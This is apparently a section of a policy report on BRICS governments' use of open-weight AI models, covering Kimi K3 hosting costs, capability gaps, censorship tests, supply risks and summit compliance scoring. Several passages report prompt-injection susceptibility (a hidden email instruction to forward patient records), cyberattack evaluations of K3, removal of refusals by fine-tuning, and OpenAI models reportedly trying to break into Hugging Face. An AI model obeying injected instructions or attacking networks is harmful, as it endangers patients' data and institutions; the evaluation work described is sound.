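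Models that are months apart can differ greatly on hard tasks. CAISI gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and calculates the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is one half when the scores are equal. On CAISI's reporting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where the DeepSeek model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

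Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models available at the same time. This gap matters a lot to a software company that wants an AI agent to work alone for a day, but much less to a ministry that wants to translate forms or answer questions about vaccines, because last spring's best model could already do both.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good test of whether a country that can download a large model can also use it. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up only 4 bits, or half a byte, each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, its technical page. The memory it needs is easy to work out:

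- 2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes
- 1.4 terabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip = about 10 chips

Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips would therefore barely hold the model. But the actual files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, a user's post on Hugging Face, explains that Moonshot keeps some weights at higher precision. The larger size raises the minimum to 12 chips, and the model also needs memory for each conversation. Two ordinary servers with eight H200s each would leave a reasonable margin.

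K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. It consists largely of 896 "experts", or blocks of parameters, and uses 16 of them each time. This saves a great deal of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need a different 16.

Chip prices vary by buyer and are hard to find. *System requirements?*, another user's post, puts 35 of Nvidia's older H100 chips at $875,000 to $1.4 million, or $25,000 to $40,000 each. The poster needed 35 chips only because they allowed a full byte per parameter. These prices are one person's rough guess, but they are good enough for an example.

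Suppose the nurses using the Ethiopian health ministry's chatbot ask 20,000 questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The ministry could buy servers for K3, pay a hosting company, or run a small model. The table assumes:

- chips at $35,000 each, plus a quarter for the rest of the server
- new hardware every four years
- 20 kilowatts for the two large servers and 1 kilowatt for the small one, plus 30 per cent for cooling
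- electricity at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour
- hosting at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the price Willison found at most of K3's seven hosts in July

It leaves out staff, though the ministry would need more engineers to run its own servers than to rent.

| Option | Paid in advance | Hardware, per year | Electricity, per year | Usage fees, per year | Total, per year |
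|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 16 chips of its own | $700,000 | $175,000 | $23,000 | None | $198,000 |
| Kimi K3, paid per use | None | None | None | $131,000 | $131,000 |
| Small open model on one chip | $44,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 | None | $12,000 |

On these assumptions, buying the servers pays off only above about 30,000 questions a day, and only if they can handle peak demand. A pilot with 1,000 questions a day would cost less than $7,000 a year in usage fees, while the servers would cost almost as much as before. At the price 凤凰网 gives, $50 per million output tokens, Claude Fable 5 would cost $365,000 a year for 20,000 answers a day, excluding input charges.

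Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of the ministry's own K3, so Ethiopia's cheap hydropower would not help much. The main obstacle is raising $700,000 in foreign currency up front. A service for many more people would need far more money. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

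Usage fees are less predictable. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August, so its very low July price is a poor basis for a budget. Fees also depend on language, because many models split Amharic into several times as many tokens as the same text in English. If K3 used three times as many, the ministry's fees would rise to nearly $400,000. Its own servers would then look cheaper, provided they could handle the extra work.

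A small model is better value if it is good enough. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the top model on a general index, while the best open model of any size scores three points below. The 23-point gap is a serious drawback for programming or research. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A small model that the ministry had carefully adapted and tested on nurses' questions could well be the sensible choice.

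Zweifel-Keegan (2026) argues in *A view from DC* that this division of costs suits Beijing. China lacks the computing power to serve the whole world from its own data centres, and when it releases weights, the countries that use them pay for the machines. He is probably right about the motive, but most countries would otherwise have to pay a foreign company for every answer.

K3's licence adds a restriction that could affect larger BRICS countries. According to Willison, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, including its affiliates' revenue, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. A ministry can run K3 for its own staff, but a state IT company such as Brazil's Serpro would probably need Moonshot's permission to offer it to government departments for a fee. Willison credits Moonshot for calling the model "open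 weight" rather than open source.

### Security, censorship and local languages

A government also needs to know how easily an attacker could take over a system built on a Chinese model. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a hospital, an email could contain a hidden instruction to forward patients' records. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the figure is out of date, but it is a good reason to repeat the test before giving any model access to real records.

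CAISI has also measured political censorship by checking how often a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, the answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The low Arabic and English figures are reassuring for users in Cairo and for many in Johannesburg. CAISI did not publish results for Hindi, Portuguese, Russian or Amharic, and agreement in those languages may not be as low. The test also covers only Chinese propaganda, so it does not measure whether an American model favours the US government's views.

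The best Chinese models of late 2025 were close to the American ones at answering knowledge questions in languages other than English. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.2 per cent on MMMLU, compared with 87.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 77.7 per cent for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. MMMLU consists of exam questions that professional translators put into 14 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Swahili, but not Russian, Persian, Amharic or Zulu.

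A model can have a good average over 14 languages and still do poorly in one of them. The questions are also American in origin, and a model that can answer them in Hindi may still do poorly with a farmer in Bihar who mixes Hindi with Bhojpuri. BRICS could fairly cheaply have local nurses, teachers and farm advisers write a few hundred questions per language. This would give members a much better basis for choosing a model than any of these scores.

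### How secure the supply is

Beijing could stop the supply of new Chinese models. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had spent a month discussing possible limits with technology companies (Potkin, *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The limits could cover the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Three unnamed people told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had taken part (China Economic Review, *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that the meetings also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026).

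No curb has stopped the major releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 three weeks after the Reuters report and those of K3.1 Pro in November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to tighten control, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might.

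Kotasthane's newsletter article *When Will China Block Its Open-weight Models?* sets out three conditions for China to restrict these models. China's AI industry would have to shrink to a handful of large companies that Beijing can coordinate, foreign developers would have to depend heavily on Chinese cloud services, and further free releases would have to bring the country little extra advantage. He expects graduated limits from late 2028. Elsewhere he has predicted export controls before 2028, so his dates are best treated as rough guesses.

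He expects, among other limits, that access will depend on a country's diplomatic alignment with China. That could favour some BRICS members over others, and India would have good reason to worry about its own access.

A country could soften the effect of a complete stop by keeping its existing copies and turning to American open models for newer ones. By Raschka's measure, the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models in early December and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The US government could restrict American open models too, though Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban this summer and decided against one.

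The United States has already briefly cut off foreign users of closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). AI寒武纪 (2026), in *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的"开源F4"*, names them as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and says that many companies that wanted a stable supply chose GLM-5.2. A hospital could manage for three weeks without its best model, but in June nobody abroad knew how long the withdrawal would last. Zweifel-Keegan cites a report that American executives feared the order would undermine their government's campaign to sell AI abroad.

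American chip policy also affects the supply of Chinese models. Since 19 November, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that if Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to about double, to a year or more.

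The rule as described covers computing power sold to Chinese companies, so it should not stop a Brazilian ministry from running a Chinese model on its own Nvidia chips. The rule could still leave the ministry with older models. It also makes Chinese customers riskier for a data centre in the UAE or India, since its owner could need a licence to serve them.

| What happens | Open weights on the country's own servers | Closed or hosted model |
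|---|---|---|
| Beijing stops new releases | Existing copies keep working; newer models come from elsewhere | Chinese services may stop |
| Washington restricts an American company's model | No effect on existing copies | Access can end at once |
| Washington restricts chip exports | Existing servers keep working; replacements become a problem | The hosting company has to find the chips |
| The developer raises prices | No effect | Higher bills from the date of the change |

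The table gives governments a fairly strong reason to keep at least one open model on local machines, even if they prefer a closed model for daily use. A small model would be enough as a reserve.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

Developers cannot take back copies of open models that others have downloaded. This protects a ministry from being cut off, but it also lets criminals keep using a dangerous model after its developer has withdrawn it. Criminals can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

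The British and American governments' AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities just before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, those models gained full control of a target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 never did.

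The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it access. Real attacks should be harder because the simulated network had no active defenders, though many clinics and town halls in BRICS countries have none either. In the tests, the American models ran without their safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot turn off.

Open models have improved since. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. If open models stay six to seven months behind the best American models in hacking ability, they will match the American models of July 2026 in early 2027. The delay helps defenders only if they use it to update old software, which public offices everywhere tend to do slowly.

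Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before they release it. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This is a sensible step, and it is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skills. But a well-funded group could supply the data itself, and a model that writes good software will also know much of what an attacker needs.

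Supporters of openness reply that outsiders can examine and fix an open model. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to audit and modify models among the reasons people adopt them. This is an advantage for BRICS governments, because Brazilian or South African officials can test K3 on their own machines without asking Moonshot, but would need Anthropic's help to test Claude with its safeguards off. Britain's AISI said it was waiting for K3's weights before running its full set of cyber tests.

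Defenders can also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used them in July to help fend off OpenAI models that were trying to break into its systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Scrutiny of open models has limits. The weights are a long list of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do in every situation. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with a full account of its training data, so an auditor cannot fully check what the model was trained on. If someone finds a fault, the developer can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

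Outside scrutiny therefore helps with hidden faults but does little about deliberate misuse. The European Union's AI Act, which Stan summarises, treats the two concerns differently. It spares genuinely open models some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". BRICS members could make a similar distinction in their own laws, although one country's law would not remove copies of a model from the others.

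## How far BRICS members carry out what their summits promise

BRICS members usually score well in studies of whether they keep their summit promises. Researchers gave them an average of 77 per cent for the group's early summits and 83 per cent for the 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia. The only AI promise the researchers assessed from Kazan scored 100 per cent. The scoring is lenient, because a member can often earn full marks by attending a meeting and continuing with its own AI programme.

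### How the scoring works

The BRICS Research Group at the University of Toronto and a research centre at RANEPA, a Russian state academy in Moscow, used to score members' compliance together. *The First Fifteen Years of the BRICS* (Kirton and Larionova, 2022) summarises their joint results. The teams have worked separately since the 2023 cycle because of what RANEPA calls "legal uncertainties". The latest scores are in *RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report* (Ignatov, Popova and colleagues, 2025). Neither team appears to have published scores yet for the 2025 Rio summit, where leaders issued a long statement on AI governance.

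The researchers first list the commitments in the summit documents, counting only specific, collectively agreed statements that members will do something in future. They then follow a few that matter to the summit and to BRICS, that they can measure, and that members could keep within a year. The Moscow team found 250 commitments in the Kazan text and scored eight. This is a reasonable way to choose promises to check, but the average score is weak evidence of how well members kept the other 242.

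The number of commitments made at each summit is uncertain. For the 2020 summit, Kirton and Larionova count 194, while Ignatov and colleagues list 45. One count may include more documents than the other. Marina Larionova worked on both studies, so competing schools of thought are unlikely to explain the difference.

For each chosen commitment, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The researchers average the members' scores and convert the result, S, into a percentage:

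P = 50 × (S + 1)

A score of 0 therefore becomes 50 per cent. If every member started something and nobody finished, BRICS would still get 50.

| Study | Summits | Commitments scored | Overall | Digital matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirton and Larionova | 2009 to 2021 (yearly scores to 2020) | 89 of 933 | 77% | 80% |
| Ignatov and colleagues | 2024 | 8 of 250 | 83% | 100%, for one promise on AI |

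In the earlier study, members did best on health and macroeconomic policy, at 90 per cent each, and worst on regional security, at 41 per cent. India led with 83 per cent and South Africa came last with 68. After the Kazan summit, Russia and China tied for first at 94 per cent, while Egypt and Iran had 69.

Some analysts of BRICS are much less complimentary. *India's BRICS Challenge*, from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, calls the group "strongest in rhetoric and weakest in implementation" and treats the New Development Bank as the main exception. Both this judgement and the scorers' can be right, because the scorers mostly count what each government does separately, while the institute looks for things the members have built together.

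### Full marks for AI

In the AI promise from Kazan, the leaders "note the need" for more dialogue within BRICS on digital technology and encourage exchanges on AI policy. Ignatov and colleagues set a somewhat harder test. For full marks, a member had to promote AI dialogue within BRICS, tackle at least one risk such as misinformation or leaks of private data, and use AI to help developing countries. Most BRICS members count as developing countries, so they could easily meet the third requirement with a programme at home.

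All nine members in the study scored +1. The study leaves out Saudi Arabia, and Indonesia had not yet joined at the time of the summit. The evidence for at least five of the nine includes the same meeting on 21 March 2025, where officials preparing for the industry ministers' meeting discussed investing in AI suited to each country's conditions and languages.

Russia's entry adds free technology courses for school pupils and grants for AI research centres. South Africa's adds an agreement with Nigeria that mentions AI and a plan by the tax service to use it. India's adds a planned training centre in Haryana and talks with Indonesia. None of the three entries includes an action aimed at AI's risks, and the scorers' own rule gives a 0 when a part is missing. A generous reader could count the March meeting's discussion of control over data as protecting privacy, but without that reading these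 three members drop to 0 and the AI score falls from 100 to 83 per cent.

Brazil's entry is stronger, because in December 2024 its Senate approved a bill with strict rules for high-risk AI. But the bill dates from 2023, before the Kazan summit, and the senators would very probably have voted on it even if BRICS had never mentioned AI. Since the scores show only whether a member acted, not why, researchers who wanted to estimate the summit's influence would have to compare members with similar countries outside the group, many of which were also writing AI rules at the time.

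The scorers also rely on public sources, mostly government announcements and news reports, which favours governments that announce a lot. The tax service's plan counts as an action even if the software never works. If engineers help a neighbouring country without publicity, their work may not raise their government's score.

Another problem is that the Kazan report covers just under seven months, while the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025), which uses a closely related method, covers almost a year. Ambitious promises should be harder to finish in a shorter period, so a perfect score after seven months suggests that the promise was undemanding.

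Finally, a Russian state academy scored a summit that Russia had hosted, and it put Russia in joint first place. This is a reason to treat the scores with care, but not to dismiss them, because the team publishes its evidence for each score and invites corrections, so outsiders can dispute specific scores.

### Scoring a promise from New Delhi

Suppose that researchers choose the New Delhi wording on cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. By the next summit, four of the eleven members have opened some of their computing power or datasets to researchers from other members. Five have held talks about sharing or signed a memorandum. Two have spent money on AI only at home. The researchers give the first four +1, the next five 0 and the last two −1:

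- (4 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 2 × −1) ÷ 11 = 2 ÷ 11 = 0.18
- 50 × (0.18 + 1) = 59 per cent

Only four of the eleven BRICS members had fully done what they promised, although a newspaper might report that BRICS had kept 59 per cent of its promise.

The wording of the promise makes a large difference. In the table, only the promise changes, while the members' behaviour stays the same. One of the four sharing members is assumed to have provided more than a million GPU-hours, and the other three less.

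| Promise | Full | Partial | None | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member gives researchers from other members a million GPU-hours | 1 | 3 | 7 | −0.55 | 23% |
| Members cooperate to make AI resources more accessible | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.18 | 59% |
| Members encourage dialogue on AI | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 91% |

In the last row, talks are enough for full marks, and the two members that acted only at home get partial credit, as they would have under the Kazan rules. A rise in scores from one year to the next can therefore mean that the leaders promised less.

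A future study might include the New Delhi AI passage despite its weak verbs, since the Kazan promise began with "note". The members' promise to implement the Rio statement would be a better choice. Researchers could check, for instance, which members had passed rules on paying copyright holders.

### What the earlier AI bodies have produced

BRICS leaders have made promises about AI since at least 2017. Ignatov and colleagues recount that in Beijing in 2022 the leaders committed to a comparative study that would lead towards a common approach to ethical and responsible AI. In Rio in 2025 they agreed on a shared statement, but it left each country free to write its own rules. In July 2026 Jiang and colleagues at Fudan University still found three different models of AI regulation among the members, which make it harder for one country to recognise another's rules.

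The next promise was an AI study group. At the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, Xi said members had agreed to set one up under the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. According to Jiang and colleagues, the group works on key technologies, algorithms, standards and uses of AI, and does joint research. It was still active in August 2026, when the institute's council met in Pune, India, and reviewed its work, according to Outlook Business' *AI, digital ecosystem integration discussed at BRICS working group meeting in Pune* (2026). The council also heard from groups on next-generation communications, internet use in industry, and exposure to electromagnetic fields.

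The study group has worked regularly for three years, which is respectable for a body with no secretariat, but it has few public results. *Global AI convergence in action*, an article from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes a 2025 workshop on cooperation and applied AI that the institute's Chinese branch organised. Published accounts of the study group mention updates and discussions, but no finished standard, shared dataset or model.

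The China-BRICS AI centre has been more visible. China launched it in July 2024 and inaugurated it in Shanghai on 3 January 2025, when the centre opened a platform for matching companies, transferring technology and training people. In July 2025, according to China Daily, it added a company committee and a guide for AI firms expanding abroad.

In July 2026 students from a BRICS summer school toured the centre. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) describes an exhibition hall where they tried MiniMax's video generator, Tencent's palm payment system, smart glasses and a robotic exoskeleton. The hall seems to be a good showroom for Chinese companies. A BRICS industry forum also listed the centre's accomplishments among its six main results, according to b2match, an events website. The number of engineers the centre has trained, or of foreign companies that have obtained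 technology through its platform, would be more useful information.

China has trained some people in AI. Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024) describes a 20-day course on AI technology and governance that Dipuo Mazibuko, a South African communications official, attended in three Chinese cities. A separate BRICS innovation centre in Xiamen organised the course in September 2024.

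| Promise or body | Began | Known results by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative study of AI ethics | 2022 | Shared statement in 2025, but no common rules |
| AI study group | Announced 2023 | Joint research and regular updates; no published standard found |
| China-BRICS AI centre | 2024 | Company committee, guide for exporters, matching platform, exhibition hall |
| Xiamen AI course | 2024 | At least one 20-day course for officials |

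The members' very different needs are part of the explanation. Jiang and colleagues note that only about 55 per cent of Ethiopians had electricity in 2022, and that sanctions make it hard for Russian and Iranian researchers to travel and work with others. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE rely heavily on Western technology, while Russia and Iran have had to manage without much of it. The Fudan team sees these differences as obstacles to buying equipment jointly or sharing computing power. BRICS may keep producing discussions because a study group can discuss AI standards without resolving these differences.

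Most of the promises with numbers have come from China alone. It is easier to be precise when only one government has to agree. At Kazan, Xi promised ten learning centres in BRICS countries within five years and 1,000 training places for education officials, teachers and students, according to Pretoria News' *Xi Jinping unveils BRICS digital education plan with 10 learning centres* (2024). The promise of ten centres can be checked in late 2029 by counting them. The compliance studies cover only collective commitments, so they will not assess these promises or Xi's later offer of 5,000 AI training places.

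### Who carries the 2026 text forward

The New Delhi passage on AI puts nobody in charge, so the work will go to whichever officials already deal with the subject. India's Ministry of Culture, in *BRICS Culture Working Group Meeting 2026* (2026), counts more than 30 areas of BRICS cooperation, 21 of which have their own ministers' meetings. AI comes up in several of these areas, including communications, industry, science and agriculture.

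The communications ministers are the most natural home for it. Their preparations in 2026 show how a subject moves through BRICS:

1. India, as chair, wrote an issues note with questions for the members.
2. The members answered a survey and submitted concept notes of their own.
3. Experts discussed them in webinars and working group meetings.
4. The working group on information and communication technologies met in Pune from 17 to 19 August, around the same time as the Institute of Future Networks' council and specialist groups on digital infrastructure.
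5. The ministers then met. According to Outlook Business' *Innovation must remain sustainable, people-centric*, their programme covered resilient digital systems, cybersecurity, skills, and innovation and startups.

Sherpas can then put the ministers' wording into the leaders' declaration. This process keeps a subject on the agenda, because members are asked for an update at each meeting. It is much less effective at getting projects finished, because the working group cannot order a ministry to spend money and the country that writes the questions changes every January. An AI project in health or farming could also go unfunded if two groups of ministers each expect the other to pay for it.

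BRICS has tried to check its own record. Kirton and Larionova credit Russia's 2020 presidency with introducing accountability through a published review of the group's 2015 to 2020 economic strategy. A similar review of the AI promises would take few resources and could include the startup fund, which is still under consideration.

### China's turn in 2027

The leaders have backed China's presidency but have not agreed to an AI programme for it. By mid-September, China had described its plans only in very general terms. Besides the expected return to AI governance, state media have suggested a focus on AI, the digital economy and green development, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of the Japan Times report. These suggestions are a fair guide to the themes, but they don't show whether China will ask the other leaders to adopt Xi's open-source community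 or run it as a Chinese project.

China can build on the AI application centres that Xi announced in July. They are planned with six groups of countries, including BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). A working BRICS centre with a budget would give leaders a concrete result to welcome in 2027, but it would have to compete with the other five centres for Chinese money and staff.

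A chair's initiative can lapse after its year ends and return later. In 2017 China introduced "BRICS Plus" meetings with other large developing countries, and Kirton and Larionova wrote four years later that the format had not outlasted that presidency. It has since returned, and Xi made his open-source proposal at such a meeting in New Delhi. So if the community does not launch in 2027, that would not mean China had given up on it.

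The Chinese government's possible curbs on the country's own models are a more immediate difficulty. If it imposes them before the summit, Chinese diplomats will be asking other members to join an open-source community that may lack China's best models.
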